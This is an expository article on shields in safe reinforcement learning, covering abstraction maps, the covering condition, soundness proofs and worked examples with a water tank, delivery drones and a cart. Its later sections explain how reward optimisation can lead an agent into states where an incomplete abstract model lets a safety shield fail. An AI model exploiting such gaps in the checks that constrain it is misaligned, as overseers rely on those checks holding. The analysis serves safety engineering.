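# Whether safety constraints on a symbolic abstraction hold when a reinforcement-learning agent optimises what the abstraction leaves out

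## Safety rules, abstract models and shields

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and it reflects only what the designer chose to score. Because the agent must try actions to learn their effects, it will sometimes try harmful ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) sorts the remedies into changes to the reward, limits on a penalty counted separately from the reward, and shields. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. It identifies unsafe actions using a simplified model of the environment, which usually leaves out most of the detail.

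*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a self-driving car to motivate its method. The safety rules are to keep to the correct lane, stop at red lights and stay under the speed limit. The reward is for arriving quickly and driving smoothly. Checking the rules requires only a few symbols, for the car's lane, the colour of the light and whether the car is over the speed limit. Smoothness depends on braking and steering forces, which those symbols don't record. The designers therefore check the rules on a simplified model of the car, while training optimises the agent on a much richer one. Whether the rules still hold whatever the agent learns depends on the exact relationship between the two models, which takes some definitions to describe.

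### States, labels and the abstraction map

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of states, including an initial state, a set A of actions, and a transition function P, where P(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function R assigns a number to each state (in some definitions, it also depends on the action). *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) adds a labelling function L, which lists the statements that are true in each state, such as "collision" or "light is red". These statements are called labels, and safety rules are written only in terms of them.

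A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general it maps the history so far to a probability distribution over actions, though many policies use only the current state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)], where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. R and L are both functions of the state, but they need not depend on the same parts of it.

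An abstraction map α simplifies the system by sending each concrete state s, the full state of the real or simulated system, to an abstract state α(s). Each abstract state represents all the concrete states that α sends to it. Those concrete states must have the same labels, or the rule would have no definite truth value on the abstract state. Any part of the concrete state that α discards is an omitted variable.

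Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments illustrate how much an abstraction can leave out. One of their agents learned to drive a simulated car clockwise round a block. Its state consisted of the car's two coordinates and the sine and cosine of its heading, while the shield received only an indication of which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The agent was rewarded for clockwise progress, which that indication does not measure. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the agent worked from screen images, and the shield from the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. In the software that Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the user writes α as a short function that selects the abstract model's variables, rounds continuous values where necessary, and drops the rest.

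### A rule as an automaton

Designers often write safety rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about how labels change over time. Besides the usual "not", "and" and "implies" (→), it has operators such as X, "at the next step", and G, "at every step from now on". The running example from Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot-water tank with an inflow valve. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one time step per second, the half of this rule that concerns opening reads:

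G( (close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open) )

Whenever the valve is closed at one step and open at the next, it must stay open for the two steps after that.

The rule is a safety specification, meaning that every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. For example, the sequence close, open, close violates the rule whatever follows. Such a finite sequence is called a bad prefix. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety specification because it has no bad prefixes. However long the drone has taken, it might still arrive.

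For every safety specification in LTL, there is a finite automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes. It reads one set of labels per step and moves between finitely many states. Five states are enough for the valve rule: closed, open for one second, open for two seconds, open and free to close, and violated. If the automaton reads "close" when the valve has been open for only one or two seconds, it moves to "violated" and stays there. The automaton does not need to store the history, because its current state records how many more seconds the valve must stay open.

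### Computing the shield

The designer first combines the automaton and the abstract model into a product. Each product state pairs an automaton state with a state of the abstract model. When an action is taken, the abstract model moves according to its own dynamics, and the automaton moves according to the resulting labels. A product state is unsafe if its automaton state marks a violation, so checking the rule means checking whether the product can reach an unsafe state.

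Avoiding an unsafe state only at the last moment is not enough. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. To find out how long before, the method replaces the probabilities with an opponent: the agent picks an action, and the environment then picks whichever possible outcome is worst for the agent. Könighofer and colleagues call a state dangerous if the environment can force a visit to an unsafe state from it, whatever the agent does. A backward search finds all such states:

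- D₀ is the set of unsafe states.
- Dᵢ₊₁ consists of Dᵢ together with every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome in Dᵢ.

The search reaches a fixpoint and stops when a pass adds nothing new. This always happens on a finite model, and the work grows only linearly with the size of the game graph. The remaining states form the winning region W. In each state in W, the agent has at least one action whose possible outcomes are all in W, so it can stay there indefinitely. The shield allows exactly the actions whose possible outcomes are all in W. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses the term "most permissive shield" for the shield that allows the largest set of actions in each state. A policy is compliant if it takes only allowed actions.

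### The water tank, worked through

The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must hold each setting for three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy. The heater's energy consumption depends on the water level in a way the designers do not know, and the abstract model does not include energy.

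Levels are in whole litres, so anything above 99 or below 1 is unsafe. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres each second when the valve is open and falls by at most 1 litre each second when it is closed. The backward search near the top of the tank proceeds as follows.

| Pass | States the search adds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Above 99 litres | Overflow |
| 1 | 98 or 99 litres, valve bound to stay open for at least one more second | One more second of full inflow gives 100 or 101 litres |
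| 2 | 96 or 97 litres, valve bound to stay open for two more seconds | Full inflow leads to 98 or 99 litres with a second still to run |

A third pass marks no more dangerous states near the top of the tank. Suppose the level is 94 litres and the valve has been closed long enough for the agent to open it. One second after opening, the level could be 96 with two compulsory seconds to go, a state the second pass marked as dangerous. The shield therefore blocks "open". At 93 litres, the level rises in the worst case to 95, 97 and then 99, after which the valve can close, so the shield allows "open". Alshiekh and colleagues report the same threshold, with no opening above 93 litres.

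Which actions are safe depends on the valve's history as well as the level. At 96 litres, the agent may not open a closed valve, but if the valve has already been open for three seconds, the agent may leave it open for another second because it can still close it at 98 litres. The abstract states in these two cases differ only in the valve's history, which the automaton adds to the product.

A similar restriction applies near the bottom of the tank. Closing the valve stops the inflow for at least three seconds, during which the level can fall by 3 litres. Closing it at 4 litres could therefore leave 1 litre, while closing it at 3 could empty the tank. So once the level has fallen low enough to force the valve open, the valve has to stay open until the level reaches 4 litres. If no water is being drawn, closing it at 3 litres would do no harm, but the shield still blocks the action because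 the abstract model allows for outflow. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is no more cautious than the model requires. For every action it blocks, some environment consistent with the abstract model would give that action a non-zero chance of leading to a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards.

In their version, the product has 602 states, most of them winning, and the shield took less than a second to compute. They then trained agents on a concrete tank whose energy use had several local minima. Agents with and without the shield both found an optimal policy, but the shielded agents did so considerably sooner.

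In this example, energy use depends on the tank's level, which the abstract state contains, and the abstraction leaves out only the formula linking the two. If energy use also depended on the temperature of the incoming water, the reward would depend on a variable that the abstraction omits. The shield would be the same in both cases, because its construction uses the two bounds on the flow but not the reward. If the heater were most efficient with a nearly full tank, the agent would learn to open the valve at 93 litres whenever it could, and the safety margin would depend entirely on the designers' figure of 2 litres per second.

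The abstract model has to be conservative, meaning it must allow every sequence of observations and actions the real system can produce. The proof that the shield enforces the rule starts from this condition. If the tank does something the model rules out, the game of Alshiekh and colleagues moves to what they call a paradise state, which counts as won for the agent from then on. They reason that the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. But every action taken in a paradise state counts as winning, so the shield blocks nothing from that point on.

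### Before or after the agent's choice

The same winning region supports two kinds of shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. With the valve closed at 94 litres, the list contains only "close". A post-shield replaces the agent's choice only if that choice is unsafe. If the agent sends "open" in the same state, the valve receives "close".

Pre-shielding leaves the final decision to the learning algorithm, which must be able to handle a changing list of actions. Several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept a mask of forbidden actions. A post-shield doesn't require this and can even be added to an agent that has finished training. However, it causes some confusion during learning, because the agent chooses one action and then observes the consequences of another. Könighofer and colleagues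 recommend crediting the reward to the action that was carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two other ways of treating the rejected action, either punishing the agent for it or assigning it the reward that the replacement earned. Under both, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the post-shield has to stay in place after training.

When a shield blocks an action, it can substitute any action the safety rule allows. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states formally that, in games where the shield has full information, any deterministic winning strategy can supply the replacements and the resulting shield still interferes no more than necessary. The choice among allowed actions can therefore take reward into account. Pranger and Könighofer mention using a fixed action, such as braking, or the allowed action with the highest estimated return, which disturbs the learned behaviour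 least. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank its actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In all these variants the environment receives only allowed actions, so the resulting behaviour complies with the rule even when the agent would prefer a forbidden action.

The shields described so far forbid any action that could end in a violation, however unlikely. Probabilistic shields keep the transition probabilities and allow actions whose computed risk stays below a threshold.

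### Why designers drop so much

Designers leave features out of the abstraction mainly to keep the model small. Each variable multiplies the number of abstract states by the number of values it can take, and the backward search has to visit every state. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, where the designer can leave out features such as the temperature and the drone's designated goal. If the goal could be any cell of a six-by-six grid, including it would make the model 36 times as large without changing what counts as a collision. They say that the best current methods can handle environments with billions of states, and that real applications may need far more.

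Dropping the goal also illustrates how routinely the reward falls outside the abstraction, since the drone is rewarded for reaching the goal. Könighofer and colleagues present this separation as an advantage. The safety specification does not depend on the learning objective, so designers can compute a shield exactly even when the full problem, reward included, is much too large for exact methods, or when they do not know the reward function, as with the heater in the tank.

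Someone still has to decide what the abstraction can leave out. Pranger and Könighofer automate this decision for a family of small grid worlds, but they write that in other environments, deriving an abstraction that preserves the safety guarantees takes considerable expertise in symbolic modelling. The designer decides by asking which variables matter to the safety rule, usually before training, when nobody has seen which states the agent will reach in pursuit of reward.

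## Why a sound abstraction holds under any reward

Suppose a drone delivers red and blue parcels, and its reward is the delivery fee, which is ten times higher for a red parcel. The shield that keeps the drone from hitting buildings uses only position and speed, so colour is an omitted variable. An agent trained on these fees will treat the two colours very differently, perhaps by waiting at the depot for a red parcel or by taking red parcels on a shorter route between two towers. As long as colour doesn't affect how the drone flies, none of this can cause a collision, however large the difference in fees.

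The reason lies in the form of the guarantee. Write Π for the set of compliant policies. If the abstraction is sound, every policy in Π satisfies the safety specification. Training searches Π for the policy with the highest expected return:

π* = argmax over π in Π of E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)]

Changing the reward R may change the optimal policy π*, but π* always belongs to Π, and the guarantee covers every policy in Π. It therefore also covers the poor policies that the agent tries early in training and any suboptimal policy to which training converges.

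Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield and the environment together form another MDP, with the unsafe actions removed. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore also converges when restricted to Π, provided that the agent can observe both the shield's state and the environment's.

The remaining step is to show that a guarantee computed on the abstract model also holds for the concrete system, where a policy can use any information the abstraction omits.

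### The covering condition

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, prove this for systems with continuous states, such as the height and velocity of a ball. They divide the state space into a grid of small boxes, each of which is one abstract state. For any abstraction map α, a cell is the set of all concrete states that α sends to the same abstract state. Their abstract model has a transition from cell C to cell C′ under action a, written C →ᵃ C′, exactly when some state in C can move to some state in C′ under a.

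Safety requires only the covering condition from this definition. If any concrete state in C can reach C′ under a, the abstract model must contain C →ᵃ C′. The model may also contain extra transitions, because each one gives the environment another move in the game, which can shrink the winning region but never enlarge it. Designers who cannot compute the transitions exactly can therefore stay safe by including every transition they cannot rule out. A model estimated from samples, however, may miss some that are required.

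The water tank illustrates the condition. Suppose the real level varies continuously and α rounds it down to whole litres, so the abstraction omits the fraction of a litre. An open valve raises the level by at most 2 litres a second, so a level of at least 93 but less than 94 litres stays below 96 and ends up in the cell for 93, 94 or 95. The abstract model has all three transitions. With the valve closed, the level falls by at most 1 litre, so it stays in its cell or drops to the one below, and the model has both transitions. The fraction affects which cell comes next, but the model includes every transition that can result.

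Computer scientists call this kind of link between two models a simulation relation. A relation between concrete and abstract states is a simulation if, whenever s is related to C and s can move to s′ under action a, the abstract model has a transition C →ᵃ C′ to some C′ related to s′. Relating each s to α(s) gives a simulation precisely when the covering condition holds. Every run of the concrete system then has a matching run in the abstract model, with the same actions in the same order.

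The abstract model can also contain runs that the real system cannot produce. Suppose that water drains from the closed tank at exactly half a litre per second. Depending on the fraction of a litre that the abstraction leaves out, one second of draining either keeps the level in the same cell or takes it down to the next. The abstract model allows both transitions at every step, so it includes a run in which the level drops by a whole litre every second, twice as fast as in the real tank. In effect, the opponent in the game can pick a new fraction each second. The shield guards against these impossible runs too, which may reduce the agent's reward.

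### The induction

Suppose a strategy on the abstract model assigns a set of allowed actions to each cell and keeps every abstract run safe. By Theorem 1 of Brorholt and colleagues, allowing each cell's actions in all of its concrete states then keeps every concrete run safe. For the shield, the proof is by induction over steps, using the winning region W, which contains only cells whose states are all safe.

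- Start: the initial state s₀ lies in a cell in W. (If it does not, no strategy can guarantee safety in the abstract model, and there is no shield to deploy.)
- Step: suppose sₜ lies in a cell C in W. By the construction of W, the shield allows at least one action there, and a compliant policy takes one of the allowed actions, a. The system moves to a state sₜ₊₁ in some cell C′. By the covering condition, the abstract model contains C →ᵃ C′. The shield allows a only if every transition from C under a ends in W, so C′ is in W.

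Every state of the run is therefore in W, which contains no unsafe states. For a rule with memory, such as the valve rule, the same argument applies to pairs of a cell and an automaton state. All the states in a cell have the same labels, so the automaton inside the shield moves exactly as it would on the concrete run.

The inductive step assumes only that the shield allows the policy's action a in C. The policy may therefore depend on the parcel's colour, the fraction of a litre, the entire history of the run or a random number, and the learning algorithm may have just updated it. The reward appears nowhere in the argument. Even a perfect optimiser with complete knowledge of the concrete system would have to choose from the same lists of actions.

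Alshiekh and colleagues also cover the case where the abstract model is wrong. They prove that the rule can fail only after the system has done something the model excludes. If the shield is working and the rule still fails, the designers therefore know that the model is wrong.

### Leaving out variables that only affect reward

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that builds shields for models written in the modelling and verification software UPPAAL. Users choose which variables to include in the grid. In the main example, the safety rule is that a bouncing ball must never come to rest. The ball loses a random part of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds the agent decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only when the ball is at least four metres above the ground. Each hit adds 1 to a counter, and the agent's task is to keep the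 total low.

The grid covers the ball's position and velocity and leaves out the counter, which has no influence on the ball. It also leaves out a clock for the time until the next decision, because the clock is always 0 when the agent chooses. The tool's developers' rule of thumb is that a variable can be left out if it always has the same value at decision time, or if it only tracks performance, such as cost. They warn that other omissions can change the transitions and make the shield unsound.

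In this example the reward conflicts with the rule. An agent penalised for each hit has a reason to let the ball lose speed for as long as possible, which moves the state towards the edge of the winning region. At the edge, the shield allows only "hit". The induction still holds however close to the edge the agent learns to go.

Unlike the cost counter, the parcel's colour is something the drone can respond to, and it can even seek out the colour it prefers. The proof still holds because the covering condition does not restrict how an omitted variable changes. The next parcel's colour may depend on which depot the drone visits, how long it waits or which customers it served yesterday. But if red parcels were heavier and the drone needed more room to stop when carrying one, the abstract model would have to include the longer stopping distances.

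### When the rule allows some risk

A probabilistic specification, written P≥1−p(φ), requires the rule φ to hold with probability at least 1 − p. The covering condition is too weak for this because it concerns only which transitions are possible. One state in a cell might lead to a collision with probability 1% and another with probability 20%. If the abstract model gives that transition a single probability, it is wrong for at least one of the two states.

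Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition. They work with robust MDPs, in which each state s and action a has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions over next states, and an adversary picks one from the set at each step. The sets represent uncertainty about the true probabilities. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which every set contains a single distribution. Given a distribution μ over concrete states, adding up the probability within each cell gives a distribution over abstract states, written μ∘α⁻¹. By their definition, α is an abstraction if any two states s and s′ with α(s) = α(s′) satisfy two conditions:

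1. L(s) = L(s′) and A(s) = A(s′), where A(s) is the set of actions available in s.
2. For every available action a, { μ∘α⁻¹ : μ ∈ 𝒫(s, a) } = { μ∘α⁻¹ : μ ∈ 𝒫(s′, a) }.

A third, technical condition ensures that the probabilities are well defined when the state space is infinite. In an ordinary MDP, condition 2 means that s and s′ are equally likely to lead to any given next cell, though they may lead to different concrete states inside it.

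Parcel colour meets both conditions. Two drones at the same position and speed, one carrying a red parcel and the other a blue one, have the same labels, the same available actions and the same chance of reaching each neighbouring cell. Their parcels differ in colour before and after the move, and their fees can differ by any amount because the definition does not include the reward function.

### Theorem 1 of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues

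Their shield keeps a violation budget, the probability of breaking the rule that the policy may still spend from the present point on. The budget starts at p. With each action, the policy also chooses how much budget it will have left in each abstract state that may come next. Write Yₜ for the budget at step t. The shield allows a choice only if, for every distribution in the abstract model's set,

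E[Yₜ₊₁] ≤ Yₜ

For example, with a budget of 0.1 and two equally likely next cells, the policy could assign 0.05 to one cell and 0.15 to the other. Each amount must also be at least that cell's β. This is an upper bound, computed in advance, on the probability of a violation from that cell when the agent acts as safely as possible and the adversary tries to make a violation as likely as possible. Once the rule has been broken, β equals 1. A shield exists only if β is at most p at the start.

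Theorem 1 states that under these conditions a compliant policy never runs out of allowed choices, and that the shield is sound for the concrete system. In symbols, for every compliant policy π and every adversary θ,

Pr[φ is violated under π and θ] ≤ p

The proof tracks the budget through a run of the concrete system. The next concrete state is drawn from some μ in 𝒫(s, a), so the next abstract state has distribution μ∘α⁻¹, which belongs to the abstract model's set of distributions. So the inequality that the shield checked on the abstract model also holds in the concrete system, whatever has happened so far. The budget is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its current value.

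Let τ be the step at which the rule is first broken, and follow the budget until step τ or step n, whichever comes first. Its expected value at that point is still at most p, the starting amount. If a violation has occurred by step n, the budget equals 1, and otherwise it is at least 0. The expected value is therefore at least the probability of a violation by step n:

Pr[τ ≤ n] ≤ E[Y at step min(τ, n)] ≤ Y₀ = p

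This holds for every n, so the probability of ever breaking the rule is also at most p.

The inequality for a single step holds given the whole concrete history, including the parcel's colour. An agent cannot violate it by taking risks only with red parcels, because the chances of reaching each cell are the same for red and blue parcels. If the abstract model were correct only on average over the colours, the agent might violate the inequality by choosing when to take risks based on colour.

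The soundness proof uses only the direction of condition 2 that requires each concrete distribution, summed by cell, to belong to the abstract model's set. The proof still holds if the set contains extra distributions, just as it holds with extra transitions in the absolute case. A designer could therefore merge the states with collision risks of 1% and 20% and stay safe by putting both distributions in the set. The shield would then treat every state in the cell as if its risk were 20%.

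### Keeping safety while losing optimality

Theorem 2 of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limits how much reward the shield can cost. Let β* be the exact value that β approximates, let δ be the largest gap between the two, and let β₀ be the value of β at the start, which must now be strictly below p. Define

ε = δ / (δ + p − β₀)

If no reward exceeds Z in absolute value and γ is below 1, then for every safe policy there is a compliant policy whose expected return is lower by at most 2Zε/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.001, p = 0.05 and β₀ = 0.03, ε is about 0.048. For Z = 1 and γ = 0.9, returns range from −10 to 10 and the loss is at most 0.95. If β is exact, the loss is zero. The compliant policy in the proof imitates the safe one, except that with probability ε it acts as cautiously as possible from the start. This saves enough budget to make up for the error in β.

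Unlike Theorem 1, the theorem requires that every abstract history, meaning a sequence of abstract states and actions, correspond to at most one concrete history that can occur. This is trivially true if α omits nothing. The condition fails if α omits parcel colour, because the abstract history "at the depot, load, parcel on board" fits both a red parcel and a blue one.

In a small example of what can go wrong, the drone loads one parcel per flight, which is red or blue with equal probability, and then chooses between two routes. The long route never ends in a collision, and the short one does 10% of the time, whatever the parcel's colour. Customers pay a surcharge for the short route at take-off, 10 for a red parcel and 1 for a blue one. The rule allows a 5% chance of collision per flight.

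| | Short route with red | Short route with blue | Chance of collision | Average surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best safe policy | Always | Never | 5% | 5.00 |
| Best compliant policy | Half the time | Half the time | 5% | 2.75 |

To imitate the best safe policy, the drone would need a budget of 10% after loading a red parcel and 0% after loading a blue one. These average 5%, which is the budget it has. But the shield sets one budget for each next abstract state, and "parcel on board" is a single abstract state. The budget for that state can average no more than 5%, regardless of colour, so the drone can take the short route only half the time. The shielded drone earns little more than half of what it could safely earn, even though β is exact in this example.

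The shield should exclude the better policy, which is safe only because half the parcels are red. If they were all red, it would cause a collision on 10% of flights. The abstract model contains no information about the mix of colours, so it cannot be used to certify that policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues justify their condition similarly, arguing that an optimal policy may behave differently in concrete states that share an abstract history. If those differences matter for safety, it may be impossible to certify the policy without knowing more about the concrete system. The compliant policy keeps the risk at 5% or less for any mix of colours, even if the agent shifts the mix by waiting for red parcels.

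The loss arises because the shield allows a limited amount of risk. A shield for absolute safety blocks every action that could lead to a violation, and under condition 2 those actions are the same for both colours. It would block the short route for both red and blue parcels, but no policy that is certain to avoid collisions could use that route anyway.

### What the proofs assume

Both soundness proofs rest on four premises about the world outside the abstract model.

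- The labels are correct. All the states in a cell have the same labels, and these match the facts, so that "collision" is true whenever the drone has hit something. The sensors must also identify the right cell during operation, because the shield looks up the allowed actions for whichever cell they report.
- The specification covers the harm. The proofs show that the system avoids bad prefixes, or keeps their probability below p. If no label records dropped parcels, a drone can satisfy the rule perfectly while dropping them on a busy street.
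- Enforcement applies at every step, from a starting state that the shield accepts. The induction assumes that each action was on the list for the current cell. A single forbidden action, caused perhaps by a delay or by someone switching off the shield after training, can take the system out of the winning region, and the proof gives no assurance about what happens next.
- The transitions are complete. The abstract model includes every move that the concrete system can make under an allowed action and, for a probabilistic rule, the correct probabilities or a set that contains them.

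The premises about labels and transitions must hold in every concrete state that some compliant policy can reach, including states nobody has yet observed. An error about states the agent never visits does no harm, but the reward influences which states it visits. Changing the delivery fees cannot invalidate the proof, though it can lead the drone into a region where the abstract model was already wrong.

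## Omitted variables that change how the system moves

An abstraction can omit the colour of a drone's parcel because colour doesn't affect how the drone flies. Speed, however, largely determines where a vehicle will be a second later, so an abstract model without it may lack some of the moves that a fast vehicle makes. Designers often reward speed, either directly or by rewarding early arrival, and this leads the agent to the states where those moves happen.

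### A cart on a short track

A cart moves along cells numbered 0 to 9, with a wall at 10. Its concrete state is its cell x and speed v. At each step the agent can accelerate, which adds 1 to the speed, brake, which subtracts 1 (a cart at rest stays at rest), or coast, which leaves it unchanged. The cart then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. The safety rule is that the cart must never reach cell 10 or beyond.

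The abstract model records only the cart's cell. Its designer built it from test drives in which the speed never exceeded 1. In those drives, accelerating always moved the cart by one cell, coasting moved it by one cell or none, and braking left it where it was. In the model, therefore, braking stops the cart at once. Every cell from 0 to 9 is in the winning region, because the agent can always brake. The shield allows all three actions in cells 0 to 8 and only braking in cell 9.

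Suppose the reward at each step is the cart's speed. Collisions carry no penalty, since the shield is supposed to prevent them. The discount factor is 0.4, so speed now counts for much more than speed later. The best policy the shield permits is to accelerate at every step. Starting at rest in cell 0, the cart moves as follows.

| Acceleration | Cell the abstract model predicts | Actual cell | Speed | Where the cart would stop if it braked from then on |
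|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | Cell 1 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 2 | Cell 4 |
| Third | 4 | 6 | 3 | Cell 9 |
| Fourth | 7 | 10 | 4 | It has hit the wall |

The shield allows the fourth acceleration because the model's only transition from cell 6 under "accelerate" leads to cell 7. The labels are correct, the sensors report the right cell, and the agent takes only allowed actions, but the premise that the model includes every possible transition is false. The model has no transition from cell 1 to cell 3, which the cart makes on its second acceleration. Anyone comparing the model's predictions with the cart's movements would notice the error then, two steps before the collision, while the cart could still stop at cell 4.

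The same shield might appear to work perfectly if the agent were rewarded for saving energy, because the agent might never drive faster than speed 1. But checking that the reward formula doesn't mention speed is not enough to rule out the problem. An agent rewarded for reaching cell 9 as soon as possible accelerates three times, coasts from cell 6 to cell 9 at speed 3, and then cannot stop.

### Three repairs

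The most direct repair is to add speed to the abstract state. From speed v, repeated braking moves the cart by v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 0, which makes v(v − 1)/2 cells in total. No other sequence of actions moves it less. A state is therefore safe exactly when

x + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 9

The left-hand side, w, is the cell where the cart would stop if it braked from now on. Braking a moving cart leaves w unchanged, coasting adds v to it, and accelerating adds 2v + 1. At cell 6 and speed 3, w is 9, so the new shield allows only braking. The cart rolls on to cell 8 and then to cell 9, where it stops, having reached the end of the track in five steps. Under this shield, a cart that starts at rest in cell 0 never exceeds speed 3, so the model needs 40 states, one for each combination of ten cells and four speeds.

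The designer could instead keep the ten cells and add the missing transitions, so that abstract braking covers every speed the cart might have. This restores the covering condition, but no shield can then guarantee safety from any cell. Even if the speed never exceeds 2, braking, coasting and accelerating can each move the cart forward one cell. Any action in cell 9 could therefore hit the wall, any action in cell 8 could lead to cell 9, and the same argument continues back to cell 0. Braking now never makes the cart slower later, because the opponent in the abstract game can pick a new speed at every step.

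A third option is to fit the cart with a governor that limits its speed to 1. The test drives then cover everything the cart can do, and the original shield is sound under any reward. The cart needs nine steps instead of five to reach cell 9, and the guarantee also depends on the governor working in every condition, including on a slope. A cap of 2 would not be enough, because braking could again move the cart by one cell.

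| Repair | Abstract states | Result | Fewest steps to cell 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add speed to the state | 40 | Sound shield, no safe action blocked | 5 |
| Let abstract braking cover all speeds | 10 | No winning region, so no shield | None |
| Cap the speed at 1 | 10 | Sound shield, slow cart | 9 |

For a cart this simple, adding speed to the abstraction is the best choice. In larger systems, doing so may add too many states to handle, and different variables are then worth looking for.

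### Choosing better abstract variables

In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) compute shields on transformed variables. A function f maps each concrete state to values of the new variables, and a grid divides those values into cells. To find where an action can lead from a cell, the method applies the action to every concrete state that f maps into that cell, then applies f to the results. Because this includes every such state, their Theorem 1 guarantees a sound shield even if f maps different states to the same values.

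For the cart on the track, w alone is a good choice of variable. It has ten safe values, so the model is as small as the one that failed, and the designer can treat every value above 9 as a collision. Braking never increases w, so all ten values are in the winning region. To reach speed v from rest in cell 0, the cart must have covered at least v(v + 1)/2 cells, which makes w at least v². When w is 4, the speed is therefore at most 2, and accelerating raises w to 9 at most. The shield allows this, so the cart can still run through cells 1, 3 and 6 and brake in time. When w is 5, accelerating at speed 2 would raise it to 10, so the shield blocks acceleration at any speed. A cart that has stopped in cell 5 can never start again, although moving off slowly would be safe.

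Brorholt and colleagues cut the number of cells and the processing time much further for a bouncing ball that the agent must keep in motion. A grid over position and velocity needed 520,000 cells and took 19 minutes to process. A ball in free fall keeps its mechanical energy, much as a braking cart keeps its w, and a grid over energy and velocity needed only 650 cells and 1.3 seconds. The comparison is rough because they chose the grid sizes by eye so that the shields looked alike. When they used a grid over energy and position instead, the method marked every cell unsafe. Energy and position determine the ball's speed but not whether it is moving up or down, and without the direction no action was provably safe.

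Another of their experiments leaves out the variables on which the reward depends. An agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The safety rule limits the pole's angle, and the agent incurs a penalty if the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from its starting point. The shield uses only the pole's angle and angular velocity. This omission is sound because the equation for the pole's motion contains neither the position nor the velocity of the cart. Brorholt and colleagues justify it by observing that the safety rule concerns only the pole, but that reason alone would not be enough, since the rule for the cart on the track concerns only its position and yet speed matters there too.

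### Averages that depend on the policy

If the abstract model contains probabilities, an omitted variable can make it wrong even when no transition is missing. Suppose a delivery robot has to take a sharp bend to reach its customers, and slips there with probability 0.1% on dry ground and 20% on wet ground. The abstract state includes the robot's position but not whether the ground is wet, so the model has a single slip probability for the bend. The designer estimates this probability from past trips, and the shield allows the bend if the estimate is at most 1%.

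Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out what such an estimate measures. Consider all the occasions on which the agent took action a in abstract state C, and let ω(s, a) be the share of them in which the concrete state was s. The estimate approaches

T(C′ | C, a) = Σ ω(s, a) · Pr(C′ | s, a), summed over all concrete states s in C

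The probabilities Pr(C′ | s, a) belong to the environment, but the weights ω depend on the policy. If 1% of the past trips round the bend were on wet ground, the average is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3%

and the shield allows the bend. Then the operator introduces a bonus for deliveries in the rain. The robot cannot make it rain, but it can wait at the depot until it does. If 90% of its trips round the bend are now on wet ground, the average becomes

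0.10 × 0.1% + 0.90 × 20% ≈ 18%

The robot slips about sixty times as often as the model predicts, although neither the bend nor the weather has changed. This can happen without a rain sensor, because a bonus for early deliveries could move the robot's trips to dawn, when there is dew on the ground.

More data from the old policy would not help. In Proposition 1 of Starre and colleagues, N is the number of times the agent took the action in the abstract state, k is the number of abstract states, and the error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and the average probabilities. The chance that the error exceeds ε is at most

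2ᵏ · exp(−Nε²/8)

With only two outcomes, slipping and not slipping, about 12 million trips are enough for 99% confidence that the estimated slip probability is within 0.1 percentage points of the average over the trips in the data. But after 12 million trips under the old policy, the designer can be very confident of a figure near 0.3% and still have no information about the 18%.

Data from the new policy would correct the estimate, but only until the policy changed again. During training, it changes with every update.

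### What the theory of state abstraction proves

Most research on state abstraction studies how much return an agent loses when it plans on a smaller model. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) brought the many earlier rules for merging states into one framework in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* draws on that framework to review five types of abstraction. One type, exact model similarity, merges two states only if they have the same rewards and, under every action, the same probability of reaching each abstract state. Starre and colleagues cite Li, Walsh and Littman for the result that merging states this way produces an abstract problem that is itself an MDP.

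Exact model similarity also makes the average independent of the policy. If every concrete state in a cell has the same chance of leading to C′, the weighted average equals that chance whatever the weights are. This doesn't depend on equal rewards, so a designer who cares only about safety can drop that requirement. The remaining requirement is essentially the condition that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues place on ordinary MDPs. A cell that contains both wet and dry ground fails it, because the chance of slipping is 20% on wet ground and 0.1% on dry. In slides on the discovery of abstractions, Jong and Stone point out that checking such a condition requires the true model of the environment. A record of abstract states and actions is not enough, because it doesn't distinguish wet trips from dry ones.

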